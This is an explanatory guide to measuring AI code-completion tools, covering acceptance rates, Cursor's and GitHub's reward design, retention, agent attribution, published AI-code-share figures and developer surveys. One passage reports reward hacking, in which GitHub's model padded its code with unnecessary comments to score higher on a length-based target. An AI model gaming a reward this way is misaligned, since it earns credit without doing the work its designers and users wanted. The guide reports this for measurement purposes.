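Designers can also raise the rate by showing fewer suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains its completion model to hold back. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each action and adjusts itself to earn more. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

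0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to stay silent when it has less than a one in four chance of success. A different pair of rewards would move that threshold, and the acceptance rate would move with it. Google makes a similar choice when it sets acceptance-rate targets to balance the value of suggestions against the time people spend reviewing them. A vendor's published rate is therefore partly a design decision.

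Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) suggests that the number of acceptances rose by roughly 1%. GitHub published comparable results for three releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, a related feature that proposes changes to existing code.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied acceptances |
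|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only GitHub's April release led to many more acceptances. The others mostly removed suggestions that developers would have rejected, which is still an improvement. If Cursor's users had previously accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 253 of 790, and rejections would fall from 750 to 537. People who had complained about interruptions would probably notice the drop. However, a 28% higher acceptance rate doesn't mean the tool helps 28% more, since users would accept only about 1% more suggestions.

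Nick accuses Codeium's competitors of protecting their acceptance rates by offering no suggestions in the middle of a line, where suggestions are harder to get right. He says that about a third of Codeium's opportunities come there. Codeium has a commercial interest in this accusation, and at least one tool has a different reason for the practice. Meta avoids mid-line suggestions because they push the developer's own code sideways, though the effect on the acceptance rate is the same.

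### Who is using the tool, and when

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. It compared accepted and rejected suggestions on more than fifty features, and counted a difference as significant only if it was both unlikely to arise by chance and reasonably large.

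Acceptance varied most clearly with the developer and the project. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted many others in the past week, and to projects where acceptance was already common. Acceptance was also associated with longer gaps between suggestions. Features of the suggestion itself, such as its length, generation time and similarity to the preceding code, made no significant difference.

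Jiang and colleagues then trained a small model to predict, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. The model was right 97.3% of the time, but their results imply that developers accepted only about one in ten suggestions in the test data, so a program that always predicted rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. That program would have found none of the accepted suggestions, whereas the model found 86% of them and was right 86% of the time when it predicted acceptance.

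The predictions depended heavily on two pieces of information. Removing the developer's past acceptance rate lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and removing the editor software's version lowered it by 7.4 points, to roughly the level of always predicting rejection. The editor version mattered because it stood in for the version of the AI model, which the company kept confidential. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions. The company says this is because programming libraries had changed while the model's training data had not, so its suggestions went out of date. That is plausible, but the versions also followed one another over six months, and the developers' work and habits could have changed in that time too.

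The study's conclusion that people will wait for better code needs more caution. Jiang and colleagues base it on the finding that accepted suggestions went to developers who had, on average, waited longer for suggestions, but the wait for the particular suggestion made no significant difference. Those developers also received longer suggestions on average, and longer suggestions take more time to generate. Meta's trials are better evidence about delay because the company assigned the faster version at random. In those trials, greater speed led to more acceptances.

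The acceptance rate also depends on who uses the tool. GitHub's study found that junior developers accepted more suggestions than senior ones, so hiring a group of graduates could raise a company's rate, while extending the tool from volunteers to everyone could lower it. Comparing the same developers before and after a change to the tool removes most of this effect.

Acceptance rates vary slightly with the time of day and week. Among Copilot users in the United States, GitHub found average rates of 21.2% in working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends, over a period when neither the model nor its instructions changed. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect of the time of day or of working days. The two results are compatible because GitHub's very large sample can establish a gap of about two percentage points, but a gap that small would fall below the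 second study's effect-size threshold. Comparing whole weeks and being wary of holidays is enough for a team.

### Why GitHub stopped optimising mainly for acceptance

Zoominfo chose the acceptance rate as its measure of success because GitHub had found that it predicted how productive developers felt better than the alternatives did. By July 2025 the rate had become the de facto measure of AI coding assistants, according to LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), which also questions whether it is suitable for that purpose. Training a tool to maximise its acceptance rate is riskier than using the rate to judge a finished tool, because training will reinforce whatever raises the rate, whether or not it helps developers.

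GitHub at first tuned Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. For example, suppose developers accept half of all suggestions that finish a ten-character name, but only a quarter of those that supply 200 characters of a function. A model rewarded only for acceptances would learn to finish names, even though those suggestions yield on average only 5 accepted characters each time one is shown, compared with 50 for the longer ones.

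GitHub added targets besides acceptance rate, including the number of accepted characters that remain in the code. Its new model had a 12% higher acceptance rate, 20% more accepted and retained characters, and 35% less delay.

With the new target, an early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured long completions too strongly, and the model began padding its code with comments. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets a higher score without doing what its designers wanted. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments.

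This weakens Nick's case for Codeium's preferred measure, characters per opportunity, which multiplies the attempt, feedback and acceptance rates by the average length of an accepted suggestion. Nick says that nobody can game it. The measure corrects for tools that make few suggestions or only very short ones, but a model that adds three lines of needless comments to a useful function will also score higher, provided developers still press Tab. Nick would take a slightly lower score in exchange for a much higher acceptance rate, because he thinks developers enjoy accepting suggestions and judge a tool partly by how often they do.

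GitHub now compares several measures in its A/B tests, including the acceptance rate, retained characters, how often suggestions appear and how long they take. Padding might improve one or two of these, but improving all of them would be harder.

### Using the rate to spot regressions

The acceptance rate is still useful for noticing that something has changed. GitHub's study recommends it for "coarse-grained monitoring", and Meta uses its own records to watch for regressions, meaning updates that make the tool worse. This works even if the rate doesn't measure value, as long as it is stable when nothing important has happened. The definition of the rate, the mix of languages and the group of developers should therefore stay the same from week to week.

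Small weekly changes in the acceptance rate mean little. If 50 developers each see 20 suggestions per working day, they see 5,000 a week. At an acceptance rate of 30%, chance alone could easily move the rate by almost two percentage points from one week to the next. The real margin is wider because decisions by the same developer resemble each other, so 5,000 suggestions shown to 50 people provide less information than 5,000 shown to different people.

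The team needs to find the cause of a larger fall before trying to fix it. In advice to customers, GitHub says that such a fall may indicate badly matched suggestions or friction in people's work. The other log entries can help narrow down the cause. If the number of suggestions displayed rose at the same time, the tool may have become faster or less cautious. If the fall affects only one language, a library may have changed. If it began on the day of an update and affects the same developers in every language, the update is the likely cause, and the team can test this by restoring the old version for half of those developers.

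A serious regression can also fail to show up in the acceptance rate, so a team should track the number of suggestions displayed as well. When Meta first released multi-line suggestions in mid-June, they typically took two seconds to generate, and developers kept typing without waiting. The number of suggestions each person saw dropped sharply. It returned to near its old level only at the end of August, after Meta cut the typical wait to 750 milliseconds and added a small symbol to show that a suggestion was coming. Developers accepted the long suggestions they saw about as often as the short ones, so an alert based on the acceptance rate might not have detected the drop.

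## Measuring how much code comes from the tool and how much is kept

The acceptance rate measures how often developers accept suggestions, so it doesn't show how much of a team's code came from the tool. To find that out, the team has to measure how much suggested text its developers accepted, how much they wrote themselves, and how much of the accepted text remains in the code later. Each measurement needs a rule about what to count, and changing the rule can affect the result more than improving the tool does.

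### Google's formula

Chandra and Tabachnyk define the share of code that comes from completion at Google as

accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + manually typed characters)

Pasted text is left out. In June 2024 the share was 50%, so Google's developers accepted about one character for each one they typed.

Leaving out pastes makes sense because a developer who moves a long function from one file to another hasn't written anything new, and counting the move would lower the tool's share whenever someone tidied up the code. But developers also paste code from a chat assistant in a browser, and Google's rule excludes that code from both the numerator and the denominator even though an AI system wrote it.

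Suppose that in one day a developer types 8,000 characters, accepts 2,000 from the completion tool and pastes 5,000, while a coding agent adds another 15,000 to the same project.

| What counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's rule, completion only | 2,000 ÷ 10,000 | 20% |
| Pastes count as written code | 2,000 ÷ 15,000 | 13% |
| Completion and agent together, no pastes | 17,000 ÷ 25,000 | 68% |
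| Completion only, but the agent's text counts as written | 2,000 ÷ 25,000 | 8% |

The completion tool did the same work in every row, so a company could cite 68% to advertise its use of AI or 8% to justify cancelling its completion subscription.

Meta uses a slightly different ratio, keystrokes saved, which Dunay and colleagues define as accepted characters divided by the characters the user typed. If the typed characters don't include the accepted ones, this gives 2,000 ÷ 8,000, or 25%, for the same day. The name is a little misleading, because the developer would have typed 10,000 characters without the tool, so it saved 20% of them, which is Google's figure. The two ratios are close when the tool supplies little code, but the gap grows as it supplies more, and Google's 50% would be 100% by Meta's method.

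Neither ratio measures the code that remains after editing. If someone types a line, deletes it and types it again, its characters count as typed twice. The ratios don't reflect key presses exactly either, because editors close brackets automatically and traditional autocomplete finishes names.

### Meta's multi-line trial

The best-documented change in such a figure came when Meta introduced multi-line suggestions. Keystrokes saved rose from 9% to 17%, with multi-line suggestions making up 16% of suggestions displayed and 42% of characters accepted. The result is now dated, since the models had about 7 billion parameters and the tool did not involve agents.

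The summary of the study credits multi-line suggestions with the whole rise, but its own breakdown supports only about half of that.

| Stage | From single-line suggestions | From multi-line suggestions | Total keystrokes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| After the multi-line release | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| After a change of model | 10% | 7% | 17% |

The release brought a gain of four percentage points. The other four came with a new model, which also improved single-line suggestions. Even the first four can't all be due to longer suggestions, because Meta was also making the tool faster during those months, and one group of speed improvements raised accepted characters by 16%.

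Single-line suggestions lost a point at the first stage. Dunay and colleagues had expected something like this, because a long suggestion sometimes replaces a short one that would have arrived sooner. Meta therefore gained less from adding multi-line suggestions than the five points they contributed. A team that adds a new type of suggestion should measure the change in the total.

None of Meta's measures in this trial tracked code after the developer accepted it. One engineer said the first lines of a suggestion were often good but were followed by several unwanted lines. Another said that long suggestions caused trouble when accepted by accident. If those engineers pressed Tab and then deleted the surplus, every deleted character still counted as a saved keystroke. Long suggestions are more prone to this error than short ones, so the true saving was probably below 17%, though by an unknown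 amount.

### Checking whether accepted code is still there

Retention is how much accepted code remains, unchanged or nearly so, after a stated time. *Measuring GitHub Copilot’s Impact on Productivity* checked each accepted suggestion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. A suggestion passed the strict test if it was unchanged, and the looser test if its Levenshtein distance from the original was below 33% of the text's length. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

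They reasoned that a developer who accepts a wrong suggestion loses time reading it and then removing it. They included the looser test because a long suggestion that needs a few corrections may still have helped. They tried four intervals because they had no firm view on how long to wait.

A small edit can push a short suggestion over the 33% limit. Suppose the tool offers the 13-character line `n = len(rows)`, and the developer keeps it but renames `n` to `row_count`. That takes eight insertions, or 62% of the original length, so the suggestion fails the test. The same renaming in a 200-character function is a change of only 4%. The test can also pass suggestions that contain bugs. If a 60-character line has `<` where it needs `<=`, the developer fixes it by adding one character, so the line passes even though the program would have given wrong answers.

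A suggestion can be useful even if the developer later deletes it. A developer may accept a block to see which library function it uses, then write a better version. Someone debugging may accept a line that prints a variable's value, find the bug and remove the line five minutes later. Developers also rewrite code that gave them a useful starting point, and GitHub's researchers concluded that providing such a starting point is what matters most about a suggestion.

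Survival also doesn't prove that the code was good. Ten minutes after accepting it, the developer may not have run it or even looked at it again. Faulty code can stay in a project for years if nobody notices the fault, and so can a needless comment. Measuring retention after 30 seconds is a reasonable way to catch accidental acceptances and quick changes of mind. Measuring it after ten minutes also catches the first round of corrections. To learn whether the code survived review, a team would have to compare the accepted text with the code that was eventually merged into the shared codebase.

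In early 2022, how productive Copilot's users felt was less closely related to retention than to the acceptance rate, and the relation to retention was generally weaker at longer intervals. The researchers suggest that accepted code soon becomes part of the file, so that later changes have nothing to do with Copilot. For example, a developer might rewrite a function because the customer's requirements have changed.

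A team also needs a rule for suggestions it can't check, such as those in a file the developer closes after two minutes. Counting them as deleted lowers measured retention for people who work in short bursts, and counting them as kept raises it. It is safer to exclude them and report how many were excluded.

### Accepted-and-retained characters

Retention can be high for a tool that hardly does anything. If developers accept three suggestions a week and keep them all, retention is 100%. The number of accepted-and-retained characters avoids this by counting the text in accepted suggestions that is still in the code when the software checks. It is the product of four things:

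suggestions shown × acceptance rate × average length accepted × fraction kept

A developer who sees 200 suggestions, accepts 30% of them at an average of 50 characters, and keeps 70% of that text has 2,100 accepted-and-retained characters.

GitHub has used a measure of this kind for years. GitHub (2023) reported that letting Copilot draw on similar text from the user's neighbouring editor tabs greatly increased both the acceptance rate and the number of characters retained. When it later described a new completion model, GitHub defined the measure as the part of each suggestion that stays in the final code, but did not publish how long the text has to stay or how it counts text that the developer edits.

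That model's 20% gain in accepted and retained characters came with a 12% higher acceptance rate. By the formula, if the number of suggestions shown stayed the same, each accepted suggestion must have left about 7% more text in the code on average (1.20 ÷ 1.12 = 1.07). That extra text could have come from longer suggestions or from fewer deletions, and only fewer deletions would mean that developers were happier with what they accepted. The new model was also faster, which may have changed the number of suggestions shown. A team with its own logs should check all four numbers in the formula before treating a rise in their product as an improvement, particularly since GitHub found that a model can increase the length by adding comments.

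Subtracting deleted characters from the tool's total but not from the developer's understates the tool's share of the retained code. Suppose that after ten minutes, 1,400 of the 2,000 characters accepted in the earlier example remain, and the developer has deleted a quarter of the 8,000 characters they typed. The tool then supplied 1,400 of the 7,400 remaining characters, or 19%. Counting all 8,000 typed characters would instead give 1,400 ÷ 9,400, or 15%.

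### How agents distort the reports

Agents write directly to files, but vendors have added them to reports originally designed for code completion. Some of the resulting fields should not be used in the same ratio.

GitHub's current usage reports are the example most teams are likely to meet.

| Field | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines suggested | Completions and code offered in chat | Agent edits |
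| Lines added | Accepted completions, code applied from chat, agent edits | Lines typed by hand |
| Lines deleted | At present, agent edits | Lines deleted by hand |
| Acceptances | Accepted completions, and chat code that the user applies, inserts or takes with the Copy button | Code copied with the keyboard |

If Copilot suggests 300 lines in a week, developers accept 90 of them, and its agent adds another 900, the reports show 300 lines suggested and 990 added. Dividing lines added by lines suggested doesn't give an acceptance rate. Here it gives 330%, because 900 of the added lines were never among those suggested. The error is harder to notice if the agent adds only 60 lines. The same division then gives 50%, which could be mistaken for the acceptance rate, although developers still accepted only 30% of the suggested lines.

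The reports also break down the lines by feature, so the problem can be fixed by dividing only those recorded under code completion. For the week in the example, this gives 90 ÷ 300, or 30%, regardless of how much the agent wrote.

The reports don't include a count of lines typed by hand, so they can't be used to calculate the tool's share of all code. GitHub's code generation dashboard shows a percentage called agent contribution. Based on its description, this appears to be the agent's share of the lines that Copilot changed, which would be around 91% in the example (900 of 990). It would still be 91% if the developers had typed another 5,000 lines themselves, so a manager would be wrong to read it as "agents write 91% of our code."

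A smaller flaw is that the number of acceptances depends on how developers copy code from chat. Clicking the Copy button counts as an acceptance even if the developer never pastes the code, but selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C does not. Two developers with identical results can therefore have different totals.

GitHub reports command-line use of Copilot separately and omits it from the main usage charts, but it includes the newer Copilot app in the main line totals. If half a team moves from the editor to the command line, the team's reported total of lines added will fall even if the amount of work stays the same. A move to the app need not reduce that total.

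Agents can also distort retention measurements. If an agent reorganises a file five minutes after a developer accepted a suggestion there, the suggestion may be gone by the ten-minute check, even though the developer was happy with it. Agents also rewrite their own work. If an agent adds 500 lines, deletes them after a failed test and adds 500 different ones, a simple count gives 1,000 added lines, but only 500 remain. Where the editor's log identifies who made each change, a team can exclude suggestions that an agent later altered. Otherwise it is better to calculate completion retention only from files that no agent touched during the interval, although these files may not be typical.

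### Attributing code that has left the editor

A team without editor logs may try to identify AI-written code from the shared codebase instead, which works to some extent for agents. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, catalogued the traces that agents leave on GitHub. Some agents list themselves as co-authors in commits. Others put their name at the start of the branch name or attach a label to the pull request. Many projects also contain a file of instructions for a particular agent.

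Searches in October 2025 found many such traces: about 2.7 million commits with an Anthropic address in the co-author line and 2.3 million pull requests labelled for Codex, OpenAI's agent. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed some sign of agents at that time, and Anthropic has since reported that the share of projects with agent activity has more than doubled.

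The lack of a trace is weak evidence that a project doesn't use agents. More than 40% of the projects with some sign of agents had none in their commits. Users can switch off the co-author line in some agents, and a few projects instruct the agent never to sign its work. About a fifth of the projects that have instruction files keep all of them out of the shared code. Counting signed commits therefore gives only a minimum, and that count can rise when an agent's maker changes the default signing setting, even if the agent writes no more code than before.

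Labels can also overstate how much code an agent wrote. If an agent writes 150 lines of a pull request and the developer then writes another 250, counting by label treats all 400 as AI-written. Individual commits are a more precise guide, but a developer may have edited the agent's code before committing it, and the final record usually doesn't show that. An instruction file is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone set up an agent, perhaps once, and not who wrote any given line.

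For work without a signature, Robbes and colleagues mention indirect clues, such as unusually thorough descriptions, emojis or a sudden rise in the rate of changes. They advise testing these clues carefully, because developers also write thorough descriptions and newer models may not show the patterns that identified older ones.

Accepted completions enter the codebase under the developer's name, mixed with typed text, and Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to identify them there. A company that attributes code by labels and signatures will therefore count them as human work, and it can measure the completion tool's contribution only in the editor.

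### What companies count when they say AI writes their code

Several companies now publish the percentage of their own code that AI generates, and managers use these figures as targets. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), a statement by chief executive Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of all new code at 75% in April 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a figure for May in *When AI builds itself*. For September, it said in a filing with the US securities regulator that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial news site. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) presented Google's figure alongside two surveys.

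| Figure | Period | What is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 50% | June 2024 | Characters accepted from completion, out of those accepted or typed |
| Google, 75% | April 2026 | "New code" that AI generated and engineers approved; rule undisclosed |
| Anthropic, over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, over 90% | September 2026 | Contributions to the codebase; no rule given in the report |
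| Sonar survey, 42% on average | 2025 | Developers' estimates of code that AI generated or significantly assisted |
| New Relic survey, mostly 51–75% | Published June 2026 | Managers' estimates of weekly output that AI generated or significantly reworked |

Only the first and third rows come with a usable definition, and they don't measure the same thing.

Google's own figures show how much the counting rule matters. Its researchers reported a share of 50% in June 2024. Four months later, Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of new code (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*). A different denominator is a likelier explanation than a halving in use of the tool. If developers accept 50 characters and type 50, and another 100 reach the codebase by other routes, such as pasting or automatic generation, the tool's share is 50% of accepted and typed characters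 but 25% of all new characters. Google has not said whether this explains the difference.

The 75% figure also comes without a counting rule. Pichai said it was up from 50% the previous autumn, which is separate from the 50% reported in 2024 for completion alone. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) presents 25%, 50% and 75% as one rapid rise, which is fair if Google counted the same way each time. An outsider can't tell whether "new code" means lines or characters, whether it includes experiments that nobody kept, or how Google counts a file that an agent wrote and an engineer then corrected. "Approved by engineers" at least suggests that the code passed some review.

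Anthropic gives more detail about its May figure, which counts lines merged to production. It explained that the true share could be higher because its system for attributing code has gaps, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. For instance, if Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines and other software generated 8 of the rest, excluding those 8 would raise Claude's share from 80% to 87%. Anthropic also said that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code.

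That makes the increase from "over 80%" in May to "over 90%" in September hard to interpret. It could be real growth, but the company's leaders were already saying 90% under the broader count, so switching from merged lines to all contributions could produce much the same increase. 金融界 doesn't say which count the filing used. LeMagIT's headline, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), changes the claim again by referring to the code of Claude itself, whereas the September figure is for Anthropic's codebase.

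The figures for output per engineer raise the same doubt. Anthropic said the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing gives more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter. Either daily output grew more than fivefold in about three months, or the two numbers were calculated differently. For example, a few people who run many agents at once would raise an average across all engineers but not a figure for the typical engineer. Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

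A company-wide claim can hide large differences between teams, as an earlier dispute shows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, then added when pressed that this was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, and that the company-wide average was closer to 50%. This was an outsider's estimate, but it is consistent with Amodei's qualification. Anyone comparing their own company with a published figure should find out which teams it covers.

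Part of the measured rise may also have occurred because Claude's code became easier to identify. Anthropic says that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before it released its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, engineers copied Claude's suggestions into their files by hand. Pasted code has no marker showing its source, so some of it may have been counted as human-written. If so, the true starting share was higher and the growth since then was somewhat smaller, though still very large.

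The survey figures depend on who answered and what they could know. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, received 979 answers to its question, all from people who had used AI at work in the past year, so non-users did not lower the average. "Generated or significantly assisted" is also a broad category. A developer who types a 40-line function and accepts two lines from a completion tool might reasonably count the whole function or none of it.

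New Relic, a software monitoring company, commissioned a survey of 200 managers and executives at larger American companies that already used AI to develop software. Of these, 67% said AI produced between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly output. Few managers watch their developers write code, so many of these answers are probably based on impressions, or on a vendor's dashboard with the flaws described above. EconoTimes rightly warns against averaging the surveys with Google's figure to estimate a share for the whole industry.

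## Collecting feedback from developers

A usage log can show that a developer deleted half of the code they accepted, but not whether they minded. The team has to ask developers that, and the answers depend on whom it asks, when it asks, and how it words the questions.

### Choosing a channel

| Channel | Who answers | When | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts and public reviews | People with a strong opinion or an urgent problem | Whenever they like | Users with mild opinions |
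| Prompts in the editor | People who are coding that day | During use or just after it | Long answers, and anyone who removed the tool if the tool itself shows the prompt |
| Periodic surveys | Employees willing to spend several minutes | Every few months | Details that people have forgotten |
| Interviews | People who accept an invitation | By appointment | Any idea of how common a view is |
| Diaries | A small, patient group | At the end of each day | Busy people and busy days |
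| A question on switching off | People who have just given up | At that moment | People who leave the tool on and ignore it |

Open channels help a team find problems it hadn't thought of. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants* (2025) analysed 361 public reviews of AI extensions for Visual Studio Code. Reviewers complained about prices, awkward set-up and heavy use of the computer's resources, which a company's questionnaire on productivity might not cover. But a team can't tell from volunteered comments how common a complaint is, as Meta's forum sample showed.

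A survey prompt in the editor reaches developers who would never post feedback. *HaTS*, by Müller and Sedley, describes how Google tracks users' attitudes with surveys inside its products. The Go programming language team used randomised prompts in two editors alongside an appeal on its blog, which produced a more representative sample, according to the Go blog's *Go Developer Survey 2024 H2 Results* (2024). A team that copies this method should sample developers at random, rather than sampling events such as acceptances. If a question appears after every hundredth acceptance, someone who accepts 60 suggestions a day will see it thirty times as often as someone who accepts two.

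Periodic surveys are better for tracking trends, provided developers keep answering them. *Measuring Developer Experience with a Longitudinal Survey* (Lin and Dicker, 2024) reports that Google has surveyed its developers every quarter since 2018. According to DX's *Measuring Developer Experience at Google*, the company randomly splits them into three groups and surveys one each quarter, so nobody is surveyed more than once in nine months. Using three groups instead of four also shifts the quarter in which each group is surveyed from year to year. Google shares a summary with all staff, because developers stop answering when they never see what happens to their answers.

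Daily diaries record details that developers would forget by the time of a quarterly survey. Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, sent engineers at a large software company a short form every working day for three weeks. Engineers who were allowed to use Copilot mentioned using AI that day in 56% of their entries. Entries from the other days often explained that the engineer had been in meetings, which is no fault of the tool, or had been editing configuration files that the tool got wrong.

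Diary studies end up with a small and unusual group of participants. Butler and colleagues started with a random list of 10,000 engineers, of whom 337 completed the first survey and 106 met all the conditions for the final analysis. Participants also tire of keeping diaries. In *Individual Differences Limit Predicting Well-being and Productivity Using Software Repositories* (2021), eight developers answered 37.5% of their daily questionnaires, and 58% of all the answers came in the first three months. A diary of two or three weeks is probably long enough for a team that wants to know how code completion fits into a working day.

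### Reaching light users and people who quit

A survey of current users leaves out developers who gave up on the tool and those who never tried it. Those who never tried it often have reasons unrelated to the quality of the suggestions. When Butler and colleagues asked engineers why they hadn't tried Copilot, the most common answer (17%) was that they were too busy. Another 12% doubted it would work well, 8% didn't know they could have it, and 6% didn't want to pay for it, although their employer provided it free.

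*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) put an open question to scientists who program but had either never tried AI coding tools or stopped using them. In 45 of the 210 answers, respondents worried about becoming less self-reliant as programmers, an objection that a better model wouldn't remove. The survey asked both groups the same question, but a team should separate them, since only people who stopped using a tool can describe what it did wrong.

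The easiest time to ask developers for feedback is when they switch the tool off. The team can add one optional question to the settings window asking why, while the developer still remembers the reason, and a checkbox for anyone willing to talk. Developers who leave the tool on but ignore its suggestions won't see that question, so the team has to find them in the usage records.

Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, paired light and heavy users of Copilot at a large software company. They counted the days each developer used Copilot over two months, then looked for pairs with the same manager, job level and main programming language but very different usage. They sent 670 invitations and ended up with 27 pairs. The lighter users had a median of 5.5 days of use, and the heavier users had a median of 33.

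Researchers interviewed pairs of Copilot users from the same team, starting with the less frequent user and then asking the more frequent one how they had dealt with the same obstacles. Because each pair shared a team, the codebase alone couldn't easily explain the difference in use. The interviews revealed much that a survey limited to enthusiasts would have missed. Frequent users tended to treat Copilot as a collaborator and keep experimenting when it failed, while infrequent users more often saw it as one more feature and dropped it quickly. Some developers also said that management expected quick gains without giving them time to learn the tool.

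Developers who make little use of AI tools may be reluctant to speak frankly when their managers are pushing AI. Miller and colleagues therefore didn't tell participants that a teammate was also being interviewed, described the study as one of "diverse developer experiences", and used an interviewer with no connection to the teams that built the tools. The sample was still limited to pairs of teammates who both agreed to take part, and it excluded developers who had opted out of telemetry.

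A smaller team can use survey answers to choose whom to interview. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, picked five interviewees whose satisfaction ranged from very low to very high, including people who had stopped using AI tools. They could choose only from survey respondents, and only 67 of the 1,231 people invited completed the survey. The problem was getting people to open it. Only 76 clicked the link, so a shorter questionnaire would have added at most nine completed responses.

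### Questions that measure one thing at a time

A developer who is asked only whether a tool is helpful has to combine several opinions that may differ. After three weeks with Copilot, developers in Butler and colleagues' study agreed more strongly that they liked using AI coding tools (the average rose from 2.72 to 3.61) and that the tools were useful (2.93 to 3.51). Trust did not change significantly, but the group new to Copilot had only 35 members, so the study could have missed a modest change. Brandebusemeyer (2025), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, found that developers reported both higher productivity and higher mental effort when they used AI in everyday tasks. The effort may have been higher because they used AI for harder tasks, but a single question about helpfulness would not have revealed it.

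The following wording keeps five matters apart.

| Subject | Question about the past two weeks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How satisfied were you with code completion? | Very dissatisfied to very satisfied |
| Time | Did completion cost you time or save you time overall? | Cost over an hour a week, cost less, no difference, saved less than an hour, saved more |
| Trust | When a suggestion looked right, how confident were you that it was? | Not at all to completely |
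| Checking | How much of your coding time went on reading and correcting suggestions? | Almost none, under a tenth, up to a quarter, more |
| Code quality | How did the code you kept compare with what you would have written? | Much worse to much better |

Each question needs "I'm not sure" and "I didn't use it" as options, or people with no opinion will pick the middle answer. Google's questionnaire in *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) includes such options. It also limits questions to a set period, such as the last three months, and reverses the order of some answers so that people who habitually pick the first option don't always favour the same side.

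Answers to questions about checking AI output are easy to misinterpret. In its questions on skill with AI, DORA asks how much effort people put into evaluating the accuracy of an AI's response. A high answer there reflects well on the developer, but in an evaluation of a completion tool it may mean that the suggestions are unreliable. This is why the table refers to time rather than effort.

Scales for time saved need particular care. In a UK government trial of coding assistants, the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) offered answers from 0 to 120 minutes a day and reported an average saving of 56 minutes. That is nearly five hours a week. A study at BNY Mellon, an American bank, used bands that stopped at "2+ hours per week", so the average British answer would have fallen into its top band, together with anyone who saved two hours. Neither scale allowed for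 a loss. A developer whom the tool delayed by half an hour had to choose zero, which pushes the average up even if everybody answers honestly. (How well people estimate their own speed is a separate problem.)

Skipped questions can change a result just as much. The Government Digital Service counted them as zero when it calculated an average satisfaction of 6.6 out of 10. If a tenth of respondents had skipped the question, the average among the rest would have been 7.3. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 57 people gained at least 25% in productivity, and gives this as 97.8% of those who answered. Including the 12 people who left the question blank would make the figure 77%, so a report should give the number of blanks.

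### Satisfaction and time saved at BNY Mellon

For *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) added two questions about Copilot to BNY Mellon's wider survey of its engineers. Around 8,000 people completed the survey, and 2,989 chose to answer the Copilot questions (the figure is 2,898 elsewhere in the paper). They were a majority of the engineers with access to Copilot.

Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, yet about 60% said that Copilot saved them less than an hour a week. Among the 2,754 people who answered both questions, the correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was 0.34, so differences in reported time saved account for only about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in satisfaction.

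The coarse answer bands probably weakened the correlation somewhat, since someone who saved two hours and someone who saved ten gave the same answer. But the bands don't explain why nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied while saving only about half an hour a week, or why more than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied while saving over two hours.

To learn what else mattered, Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 people for 30 to 45 minutes each: three early in their careers, five further along in them, and three managers. They grouped the answers into six factors and proposed questions for each, some of which appear here, shortened.

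| Factor | What interviewees described | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Fewer interruptions to colleagues and fewer web searches | What do you still ask teammates about? |
| Frustration and mental effort | Less tedium in routine work, but sometimes four or five attempts to get a correct answer | How often do wrong or irrelevant suggestions frustrate you? |
| Rate and quality of task completion | Tests that might take a day without AI, finished within an hour | Which kinds of task go faster? |
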